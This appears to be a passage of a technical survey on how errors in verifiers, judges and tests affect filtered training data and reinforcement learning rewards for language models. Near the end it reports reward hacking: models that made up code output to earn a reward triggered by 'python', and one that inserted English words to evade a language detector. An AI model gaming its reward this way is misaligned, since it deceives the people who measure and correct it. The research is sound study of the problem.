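The generator's strength mainly affected the false-accept rate. In mathematics, a Qwen2.5 verifier with 72 billion parameters accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even with perfect recall, the ratio of recall to false-accept rate (R/F) would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2. If 20% of a generator's answers are correct, filtering with a ratio of 1.2 raises that share to only 23%. Wrong answers from weak generators often contain contradictions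 or obvious slips, whereas those from strong generators are more likely to follow consistently from one early mistake.

Problem difficulty mainly affected recall. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the same study, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The filtered data therefore favours easy problems even more than it would with a perfect verifier.

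Zhou and colleagues' analysis suggests that these false rejects are often not random, so extra samples may not make up for them. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the candidate, and their own solutions were wrong more often on hard problems. The researchers found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejects they examined on hard problems. A verifier that makes the same mistake each time it checks a problem will reject every correct answer to it and accept any candidate that contains that mistake.

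Stronger verifiers didn't solve this problem. As verifiers improved, the average of their recall and their rate of rejecting wrong answers levelled off at around 0.65 on hard mathematics problems. Guessing would score 0.5, and on hard reasoning problems the average was below that.

A weaker generator can be a better choice for a developer if its mistakes are easy to catch. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, and 2.5 points more accurate afterward. The smaller model also costs less to run, so it can supply more candidates for the same budget. Using it is less helpful for problems it never solves.

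### Which model should do the checking

Recall and the false-accept rate describe the verifier, but the value of a filter also depends on the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine all of these in a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solve rate.

At a solve rate of 0.20, the strict verifier A from the earlier comparison has a precision of 0.91 and a gain of 0.71, while the lenient verifier B has a gain of 0.50. Recall affects the gain only through precision, so a verifier that accepts one in a thousand correct answers and no wrong ones gets the highest possible gain. The measure therefore suits a developer who can easily generate many samples, and it should be read together with yield.

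Verifier gain resembles Song and colleagues' gap, but it pools the accepted answers to all problems instead of averaging over problems. Pooling can make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one. Precision is 90% and the solve rate is 50%, so the gain is 40 points, even though the verifier doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on either problem.

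Lu and colleagues measured the gain for 37 models on nine sets of problems. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

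To find out why, the researchers measured how similar the written solutions were for each pair of models. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. These errors are correlated because a verifier that reasons like the generator also accepts the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Such answers pass every time in the example with five verdicts, so more votes or samples will not remove them. A verifier from another model family is more likely to have different weaknesses, but different models can still share many, as with the nine judges that together gave only two votes' worth of information.

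The strongest model families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining, but their models were older and had only been pretrained. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. A model that has already corrected the mistakes it can find has few left to catch in a second check. This is especially relevant to current models, since nearly all of them reason at length before answering.

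Gains were also larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for general knowledge and specialised science. Freivalds' algorithm can check a matrix product faster than recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues write that no shortcut exists. The models probably recomputed the product, so a verifier may need instructions or a program to benefit from an easy check.

A different model isn't always the better choice, as Llama-2's selection of its own news summaries showed in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

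### Combining weak verifiers

If no single verifier is good enough, a developer can combine several and give the more reliable ones more weight. It is hard to tell which are reliable without labelling thousands of answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree.

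Let verifier i have recall Rᵢ and false-accept rate Fᵢ. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the share of answers that verifiers i and j both accept is

aRᵢRⱼ + (1 − a)FᵢFⱼ.

A developer can observe this share without knowing which answers are correct. Each verifier's yield gives another equation, and a small labelled sample gives the solve rate a. With 33 verifiers there are 66 unknown rates, but the 33 yields and 528 pairs give 561 equations. Weaver converts every score to accept or reject, drops the least useful verifiers, and finds the rates that best fit the observed shares.

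It then calculates the probability that each answer is correct. As with a single filter, each acceptance multiplies the odds by Rᵢ/Fᵢ, but Weaver also uses rejections, which multiply them by (1 − Rᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ). For the two verifiers from the earlier comparison, the multipliers are:

| | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A (R = 0.40, F = 0.01) | 40 | 0.61 |
| Verifier B (R = 0.95, F = 0.10) | 9.5 | 0.056 |

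Acceptance by A is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but rejection is only weak evidence that it is wrong. At a solve rate of 0.20, an answer that both accept is about 99% likely to be correct. A combination can make good use of a verifier with low recall, because other verifiers can accept the correct answers it rejects. High false-accept rates do more damage than low recall, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues name them as the factor that limits the reliability of judges and reward models.

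To test Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver selected the one it rated most likely to be correct. Averaged over four benchmarks, 87.7% of the selected answers were correct, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer and 68.4% for a single attempt. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of the questions. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models with equal weights reached only 69.1%, so the weighting was important. Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores, kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification.

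Selecting the best of 100 answers is easier than filtering training data, because the best answer only has to rank above the others. A filter also needs a threshold, such as a 99% probability of being correct, which works only if the probabilities are accurate. Weaver's calculation assumes that verifiers make errors independently. Two verifiers with the same weakness will agree often, so the calculation can overestimate their reliability and assign too high a probability to the wrong answers that both accept.

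### A strict check on a model's own answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can improve by training on its own answers with no answer keys, tools or other models. Their filter has three checks:

1. The model guesses the question from the answer alone, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, calculation or logic.
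3. It judges whether the answer is complete and correct.

The researchers repeated each check up to five times and rejected an answer after a single unfavourable verdict. At the strictest setting, an answer needed 15 favourable verdicts. They also varied the number of candidates per question. The table gives the average change in Qwen3-4B's score, in percentage points, on two tests in each subject.

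| Candidates per question | Verdicts per check | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The stricter filter made the results worse in mathematics and science when each question had one candidate answer, but better in all three subjects when each had eight. This is expected of a verifier with modest recall, because a question with more candidates is more likely to have a correct answer accepted. The researchers kept only the first accepted answer to each question, so extra candidates mostly added new questions to the training data. Keeping every accepted answer reduced the improvement in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

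The pattern is less consistent across all the settings. The best result in science came from four candidates and three verdicts, and in coding a single candidate did better than four at every level of strictness. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

A simpler filter that checked five times whether the answer was correct improved the mathematics score by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. Lee and Liang attribute the difference to the variety of the checks. It could also be because the three checks were stricter, since an answer had to pass three times as many verdicts under them.

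These gains are larger than Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen3 suggest. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues used a single verdict, which keeps recall high but lets many wrong answers through. Lee and Liang's results show that a model can benefit from its own strict judgement, even though a verifier should ideally differ more from the model it checks. They didn't report the filter's recall or false-accept rate, so it's unclear how clean the data were.

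### Weighting answers instead of rejecting them

Letting a model judge run code can make it stricter. In *T1* (2025), a verifier that checked calculations with Python removed many of the wrong answers that a model judge had accepted. It also rejected some correct answers, mainly because the model had written faulty Python.

Liao and colleagues used a similar but much less accurate tool in a form of reinforcement learning without answer keys. The model answers each question 64 times, and training rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes the mistake more common. To prevent this, they had a second small model translate each solution into Python, run it, and compare the result with the solution's final answer. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 41% to 59% of all correct answers.

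Filtering with a verifier this poor would leave mostly wrong answers, but its judgments can still improve a vote. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and of the 64 attempts, 20 answer 12, 14 answer 15, and the rest are scattered. The verifier accepts four of the 12s and eight of the 15s. If an accepted attempt counts as five votes and a rejected one as one, 12 receives 36 votes and 15 receives 46. The correct answer wins because the verifier accepted a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones.

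On another question, the verifier might reject 40 attempts that give the correct answer, because it can't translate their method into code, and accept one that gives a wrong answer. With weighted votes, the correct answer still wins by 40 to 5, but if the developer discards rejected attempts, only the wrong answer is left.

Weighted voting did better than plain majority voting for all five models on all three mathematics benchmarks. With a weight of five, the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. A weight of two worked nearly as well, but discarding the rejected attempts made the results worse. But a verifier with only half a billion parameters was so unreliable that weighting by its votes made the chosen answers less stable than those from plain majority voting.

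A developer could apply the same idea to fine-tuning by giving doubtful solutions a small weight instead of removing them. Liao and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be riskier than voting. Scattered wrong answers don't affect the result of a vote if another answer is more common, but a fine-tuned model would learn from every wrong solution that kept some weight.

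## Controlled tests of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

A wrong solution in the training data gives the model a bad example, while a false reject only deprives it of a good one. To compare the two costs, an experiment has to vary one kind of error while holding the other, and the amount of data, fixed. Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment varied only false accepts. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, varied both. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who tested verifiers on hard problems.)

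### Games that have to launch

The first task was to write a complete video game for the Godot engine from a one-paragraph description. A project combines settings, scenes and scripts, and one unreadable script can stop it from running. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 111 reference projects from ten families of games, such as platformers and strategy games. They tested it on 25 tasks from four other families.

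The fine-tuned model wrote eight candidates for each training task, for a total of 888. A strict check launched each game, required that no errors appear while its files loaded, and accepted 73 candidates. A lenient check accepted 887 because it only opened and closed the project, which often works even when the scripts are unreadable. If a clean launch is the standard of correctness, the lenient check has a recall of 1 and a false-accept rate of 814 in 815.

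After removing duplicates and keeping at most two games per task, the researchers had 67 projects from the strict check. They added these to the reference projects, retrained from the original model, and repeated the cycle twice.

| Training data | Clean launches on the test families |
|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% |
| One round with the strict check | 13.6% |
| Two rounds | 30.9% |
| Three rounds | 42.2% |
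| One round with the lenient check | 8.6% |
| Reference projects plus 67 duplicates of them | 5.6% |

With the lenient check, 54 of the 67 added projects were broken and the gain from the first round disappeared. Adding duplicates made the model worse, so the strict check's gain didn't come simply from having more rows. Adding only eight of the 67 projects that passed the strict check produced about half of the full gain, raising the launch rate to 11.3%.

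A game that launches can still be poor, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model that was not used in training judge whether the games followed their descriptions. The number that both launched and followed their descriptions rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates over the three rounds. They had avoided training on the benchmark's own visual judge because its scores were easy to inflate. Replacing plain rectangles with randomly chosen pictures raised a game's art score 1.8-fold.

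### The price of wrong programs

The game experiment compares an exact check with a nearly useless one. To study checks of intermediate accuracy, the researchers used introductory programming problems from APPS and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. After light fine-tuning, the model solved 20.4% of 470 test problems on the first attempt. The researchers built datasets of 1,300 programs in which a chosen share passed every test and the rest were wrong answers to the same problems. They trained on each dataset with 23 random seeds.

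| Precision of the dataset | Gain in percentage points | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. If the same rule held for verifiers A and B from the earlier comparison, equal amounts of accepted data would give 91% of the full gain with A and 70% with B at a solve rate of 0.20, and 45% and 16% at a solve rate of 0.02. Unlike in Feng and colleagues' theorem, there was no sudden failure when wrong answers became the majority, probably because wrong programs fail in many different ways.

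The rule also depends on how wrong the programs are. In a separate comparison, training on 1,300 programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test left the model's score unchanged. Training on failing programs that passed at least half of their tests raised the score by 2.11 points, compared with 5.15 for fully correct programs. The model evidently learned something from these near misses, as may also have happened in the eigenvalue experiment. A more realistic lenient check accepted every program that passed at least half of its tests, including the correct ones, and led to a score only 0.98 points lower than the strict check did.

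### Hiding correct programs

Zhou and colleagues drew 48 candidate programs per problem and built datasets of 944 rows each. To simulate false rejects, they hid a random share of each problem's correct programs before choosing the rows. To simulate false accepts, they replaced a quarter of the rows with wrong programs for the same problems. The table gives the change in test score, in percentage points, relative to training on a dataset from an error-free verifier.

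| Simulated errors | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of correct programs hidden | −0.15 | Includes zero |
| Half hidden | +0.16 | Includes zero |
| Three quarters hidden | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| A quarter of rows wrong | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| Half as many wrong rows, plus some hidden programs | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

Each problem has the same number of rows in every dataset. Suppose a problem has 12 correct programs and two rows. With an error-free verifier, any two of the 12 can fill the rows. If a verifier wrongly rejects nine, three remain, which is still enough. Because the nine are chosen at random, the remaining three are typical of the original 12. The dataset still covers the same problems, with the same balance of easy and hard ones.

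The experiment therefore measures the harm from false rejects after a developer has replaced the lost examples. It supports the argument for modest recall under that argument's own assumptions. It excludes problems where a false reject leaves no correct answer. At a recall of 0.25, keeping the same coverage of those problems would take about four times as many candidates.

The two error levels also use different scales. False rejections are measured as a share of correct candidates, and false acceptances as a share of accepted rows. If a fifth of the candidates are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, a dataset that is a quarter wrong corresponds to a false-accept rate of only about 8%. A verifier with that error rate did clear harm, while rejecting 75% of correct answers caused no harm detectable with eight training seeds.

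Replacing correct rows with wrong ones both adds bad examples and removes good ones. The researchers ran a further test to separate these effects and found that most of the harm came from the wrong rows. They used the 708 correct rows from the dataset that was a quarter wrong. A model trained on these plus the 236 wrong rows scored 2.17 points below the error-free result. With the wrong rows deleted, the score was 0.91 points below, although the model then had less data and fewer training steps. With copies of correct rows in their place, the score was 0.40 points above, a difference that could be due to chance.

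### More sampling behind each check

A strict verifier needs more candidates, but the extra candidates can be worth generating. Zhou and colleagues compared eight and 32 candidates per problem, keeping 900 rows for training each time. With the strict check, using 32 candidates raised the test score by 1.62 points, probably because the extra attempts solved problems the first eight had missed. With a partial check, which kept programs that passed at least half but not all of their tests, the increase was 0.31 points, and the true effect could be zero. Eight candidates with the strict check gave a score 1.78 points higher than 32 with the partial check.

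This comparison makes the strict check look somewhat better than it is, because the partial check admitted no fully correct programs, whereas a real lenient verifier would accept many. Fixing the number of rows also hides how many more candidates a strict check needs. The launch check accepted about one game in 12, so filling a given quota took about 12 times as many candidates as with the lenient check. Fewer candidates were needed as the generator improved. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 4.6% to 17.5% over successive rounds.

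All of these models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the games results come from only 25 test tasks. The programming problems were introductory. A more important limitation for false rejects is that the researchers hid correct programs at random, while a real verifier might reject every solution that uses a particular method. The experiment doesn't show what a model would lose by never seeing that method.

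### The same errors as a reward

The result changed when Zhou and colleagues used the verifier as a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 50 programming problems that it initially solved 25% to 75% of the time, drawing eight answers per group. One simulated verifier rejected 25% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Another accepted every correct answer and 25% of wrong ones.

| | No errors | False accepts | False rejects |
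|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that gave no training signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| True solve rate on the training problems | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

A group in which all eight answers are correct normally gives no signal, because every answer has the same reward. If the verifier rejects two of the eight, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The six accepted answers each get a weight of +0.58 and the two rejected ones get −1.73, so training pushes the model away from two correct answers on a problem it had already solved. If each correct answer has a 25% chance of being rejected, 90% of all-correct groups are affected. A verifier that makes only false accepts doesn't affect these groups, because it accepts every correct answer.

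False rejects therefore produced more training signal, but much of it pushed the model in the wrong direction. On new problems, the model trained with false rejects scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false accepts, but the interval ran from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 higher. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the training signal than for the final scores.

False rejects by real verifiers can also hurt reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues added a second verifier to recover correct answers that rule-based checks reject, which raised pass rates on mathematics benchmarks by up to 10% and sped up training.

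### Deriving the factor J

For random errors, simple arithmetic gives the strength of the training signal. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 with probability R and a wrong one with probability F. The average reward over all answers is the yield, y = aR + (1 − a)F. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean. In a large group, this puts the average correct answer above zero by

R − y = (1 − a)(R − F),

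and the average wrong answer below zero by a(R − F). With a perfect verifier, R − F is 1. Random errors therefore multiply both amounts by

J = R − F,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A filter's precision depends on the ratio R/F, whereas this signal depends on the difference. The strict verifier A, with R = 0.40 and F = 0.01, has a J of 0.39. The lenient verifier B, with R = 0.95 and F = 0.10, has a J of 0.85. A gives the cleaner filtered data, but B gives the stronger signal.

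*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds the same factor for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, which makes the gap between the average weights of correct and wrong answers

J / √(y(1 − y)).

A perfect verifier gives a gap of 1/√(a(1 − a)). Dividing the first gap by the second gives exactly the correlation between the verdict and correctness, the quantity that fits Wei's low-noise condition. These are its values for the two verifiers:

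| Solve rate | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

B is much better on easy problems, but A is slightly better on the hardest ones, where even a 10% false-accept rate means most rewards go to wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this signal through training. In their simplest model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the solve rate changes at a speed of

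η × J / √(y(1 − y)) × a²(1 − a)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of a(1 − a) appears because the method has to see both correct and wrong answers to compare them. The other appears because probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to shift. If the model never solves a problem, a is 0 and nothing changes, however good the verifier is.

In Rad and colleagues' model, the solve rate rises towards 1 when J is positive, has no tendency to move when J is zero, and falls towards 0 when J is negative. As long as J stays positive, verifier errors change how long learning takes but not where it ends.

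### Tests of the prediction

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped verdicts at random. It started at 12.8% on separate validation problems and reached these scores after 1,410 steps:

| J | Recall | False-accept rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
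| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

The reversal at J = 0 is clear. But at J = 0.3 false accepts did more harm than false rejects, the reverse of what happened in Zhou and colleagues' GRPO runs. The standard deviation can explain both results. For a given J, the formula predicts that false rejects slow learning less than false accepts when the solve rate is below one half, and more when it is above. This is because false accepts have more chances to disturb the rewards on hard problems, where most answers are wrong, and false rejects have more chances on easy problems, where most answers are correct. Rad and colleagues' model solved few of its problems, while Zhou and colleagues' model was solving well over half of its training problems by the end.

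Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, also found that false rejects degraded results faster than false accepts. They trained two small models on grade-school word problems, which may have been easy enough to fit this explanation. They then drew more answers per problem to test whether more computation makes up for verifier errors. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computation helped less than the last.

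That result counts against "rate, not fate" as a practical guide, since developers stop training long before any theoretical endpoint. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether the scores would eventually meet. When training includes the common penalty for moving away from the original model, the final solve rate depends on the balance between that penalty and the reward signal, so a smaller J lowers the final solve rate as well as slowing learning. J can also fail to predict how an individual model behaves. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

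*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. When a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, but nearly every answer it rejected was wrong. Filtering with such a verifier would leave most of the wrong answers in the data, but reinforcement learning can still use the rejected answers as counterexamples and treat the accepted ones as unlabelled.

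### Errors that affect a whole group

How errors are distributed within a group of answers also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained several models on basic Python problems from MBPP, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In one set of runs, they occasionally reversed every test result for all 16 answers in a group, choosing the groups afresh each time.

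Other papers often cite this work as showing that training tolerates noise of up to 15%. The revised version reports a more favourable result. Qwen3-8B's score, averaged over two late checkpoints, stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result at reversal rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. But the test used only 90 validation problems, and the interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues are also more cautious in this version and don't claim a general safe level.

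At a rate of 10%, the effect depended on what the researchers reversed:

| Reversed results | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a group | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Reversing every reward in a group changes each weight Aᵢ to −Aᵢ. If this happens with probability p, the average weight is (1 − 2p)Aᵢ. At p = 0.1 the average is 80% of the original, which matches J, because recall is 0.9 and the false-accept rate is 0.1. Reversing the rewards of single answers at the same rate gives the same J but does more harm. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group does no harm because their rewards stay equal. Reversing answers one by one leaves all 16 unchanged only about 19% of the time. Otherwise, training arbitrarily favours some correct answers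 over others.

The researchers also varied false rejects and false accepts separately for whole groups of answers, but this test can't show which error is worse. A false reject gives every answer in the group a reward of 0, and a false accept gives every answer a reward of 1. Either way, all the answers in the group get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

Results with language models as judges were less encouraging than those with controlled noise. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The comparison doesn't establish that lower precision caused the worse result.

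### Delay, plateau and collapse

A model can learn to exploit a verifier's errors only if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and added random and patterned errors to an exact verifier. The models initially solved about a fifth of the problems.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
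| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo also finished well below the error-free result when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. The two models differed in which kind of random error did more harm, so the solve rate doesn't fully explain the results.

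When the verifier accepted wrong answers that fit a pattern, accuracy plateaued or collapsed. With the 10% tolerance, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the reward did little to improve accuracy further. Accepting answers that started with "Certainly" also caused a plateau, because adding the word didn't interfere with the arithmetic. Accepting answers that contained "python" caused a collapse, because the models wrote code to include the word and then made up the code's output, which destroyed their ability to solve the problems.

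The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A one-sided tolerance, which accepted wrong answers only above or only below the true value, admitted fewer wrong answers than a two-sided one. It still led to worse results because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using the exact verifier once every ten steps largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks for persistent errors of this kind in an existing set of programming tests.

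Patterned false rejects usually only delayed improvement, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Models can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some correct answers. Egashira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rejects every answer from a particular domain gives the model no useful signal there.

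## When the rejected correct answers have something in common

Hiding three quarters of the correct programs at random did no measurable harm in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, because the remaining programs were typical of the hidden ones. Real verifiers reject particular kinds of correct answer, such as those written in words or solutions to problems with faulty tests, so those kinds are rare or missing in the training data. The argument that modest recall is enough relies on false rejects being unrelated to anything the model has to learn, which is often untrue.

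### How an average hides a missing class

Suppose a generator makes 50,000 attempts, 80% of them at problems with numerical answers and 20% at problems whose answers are short phrases, such as "all even numbers above 2". For each kind of problem, 20% of the attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong answers. But its recall is 0.80 for numbers and 0.05 for phrases.

| | Correct candidates | Correct survivors | Wrong survivors | Recall | Precision |
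|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 8,000 | 6,400 | 320 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Phrases | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.05 | 56% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,500 | 400 | 0.65 | 94% |

An average recall of 0.65 and a precision of 94% would satisfy most developers. Yet phrases have fallen from 20% of the correct answers to 1.5%, and almost half of the surviving phrases are wrong. In general, a class's share of the correct survivors is

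share before filtering × recall for the class / average recall,

which here is 0.20 × 0.05 / 0.65.

Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many survivors of every kind and leave the 1.5% unchanged. A developer who knew about the problem could make 16 times as many attempts at the phrase questions alone. That would restore the balance between the classes, but precision for phrases would still be 56%. It would also help only if the accepted phrases were typical; if the verifier accepts only single-word phrases, more attempts will add more single words to the training data.

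Some patterns in the rejected answers do little damage. If a verifier rejects "0.5" but accepts "1/2", a model that can write both loses nothing important by learning to write fractions. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a verifier that rejected a common LaTeX format, and these models ended up almost as accurate as those trained without verifier errors. The damage is greater when the rejected answers cover a topic, a method or a level of difficulty that the accepted ones don't.

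### Mathematics answers that are hard to match

Xu and colleagues audited answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt more than 250,000 problems four times each, and examined 226,000 rejected answers that the model had boxed as instructed. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. They reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

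The 87,000 false rejects were spread unevenly. In one source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The most common cause of false rejects was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

A checker can reject every correct answer to a problem. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on difficult problems, with eight attempts at each, the checker found no correct answer for about half of them early in training, while the language models found none for only about 35%. A filter using the same checker would have dropped the difference, about 15% of the problems, although the model had solved them.

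Developers can avoid such errors by choosing problems whose answers are easy to match, but this leaves hard-to-match problems out of the training data. To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions in three ways. The first version used questions with simple answers and the rule-based checker. The second used questions that had produced false rejects, with the same checker. The third used the same questions as the second, but a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. The table shows the scores in percent, including those on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to match.

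| Training questions | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to match | Rules | 53.0 | 72.6 | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Hard to match | Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard to match | Rules and recheck | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |

Training on easily matched questions lowered the score on HardVerify-Math by almost 16 points but barely lowered the scores on MATH or the olympiad problems. The AMC competition scores varied more, but in no consistent direction. For example, a version of the model specialised in mathematics got its best AMC score after training on the easily matched questions. A developer who looked only at the usual benchmarks could easily miss the drop on HardVerify-Math.

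The answer format may not explain all of it. Half of HardVerify-Math came from the same collection as the hard-to-match training questions (though the researchers avoided overlap), and the two training sets may also have differed in difficulty. The lower two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the verifier changed. Correcting its false rejects added 10 points. Part of that gain is probably specific to reinforcement learning, where false rejects do more harm than in a filter.

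### Stricter tests and easier problems

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied the same difficulty in fine-tuning for code. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, wrote programming problems, solutions and tests. The researchers then fine-tuned Command 7B, a much smaller model from Cohere, on 70,000 of the solutions that passed a filter. Every version also trained on the same amount of public competition code and a little non-programming text. The scores below are the percentage of test problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over six benchmarks and three training runs unless stated otherwise.

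Every version had 70,000 synthetic solutions, so a stricter filter changed which solutions the model was trained on but not how many. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again.

Another language model rated the difficulty of the surviving problems, and the share of hard ones fell as the number of required tests rose. Even a perfect verifier favours easy problems, and faulty tests make the effect worse. If a test wrongly fails a correct solution 5% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, recall with one test is 0.95 and 0.80 respectively. When a solution must pass four tests with independent errors, recall falls to 0.81 and 0.41, so a correct solution to a hard problem is about half as likely to survive as one to an easy problem.

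Gureja and colleagues tested directly how much the hard problems matter by building two datasets, each with 40% medium-difficulty problems. The rest of the first dataset was 40% hard and 20% easy, and the rest of the second was 20% hard and 40% easy. The model trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher, even though the solutions in both datasets had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Better tests, unlike more tests of the same kind, did help. The researchers compared three ways of having a model write them:

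- Minimal tests came from the problem description alone, with at least three per problem.
- For structured tests, the model also saw a solution and the existing tests, and aimed for eight that covered unusual inputs.
- For contrastive tests, it saw several solutions and tried to write tests that would tell them apart.

When solutions had to pass every test, structured tests gave a score 3 points higher than minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point.

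### Accepting solutions that fail a test

The researchers also varied the share of tests a solution had to pass, from 10% to 100%. In most programming languages, thresholds of 60% to 80% gave better models than requiring every test. The effect of lowering the threshold depended on the type of test. On LBPP, a benchmark of harder problems, going from 100% to 70% raised scores by about a point with structured tests and somewhat less with contrastive ones, but reduced them by half a point with minimal ones.

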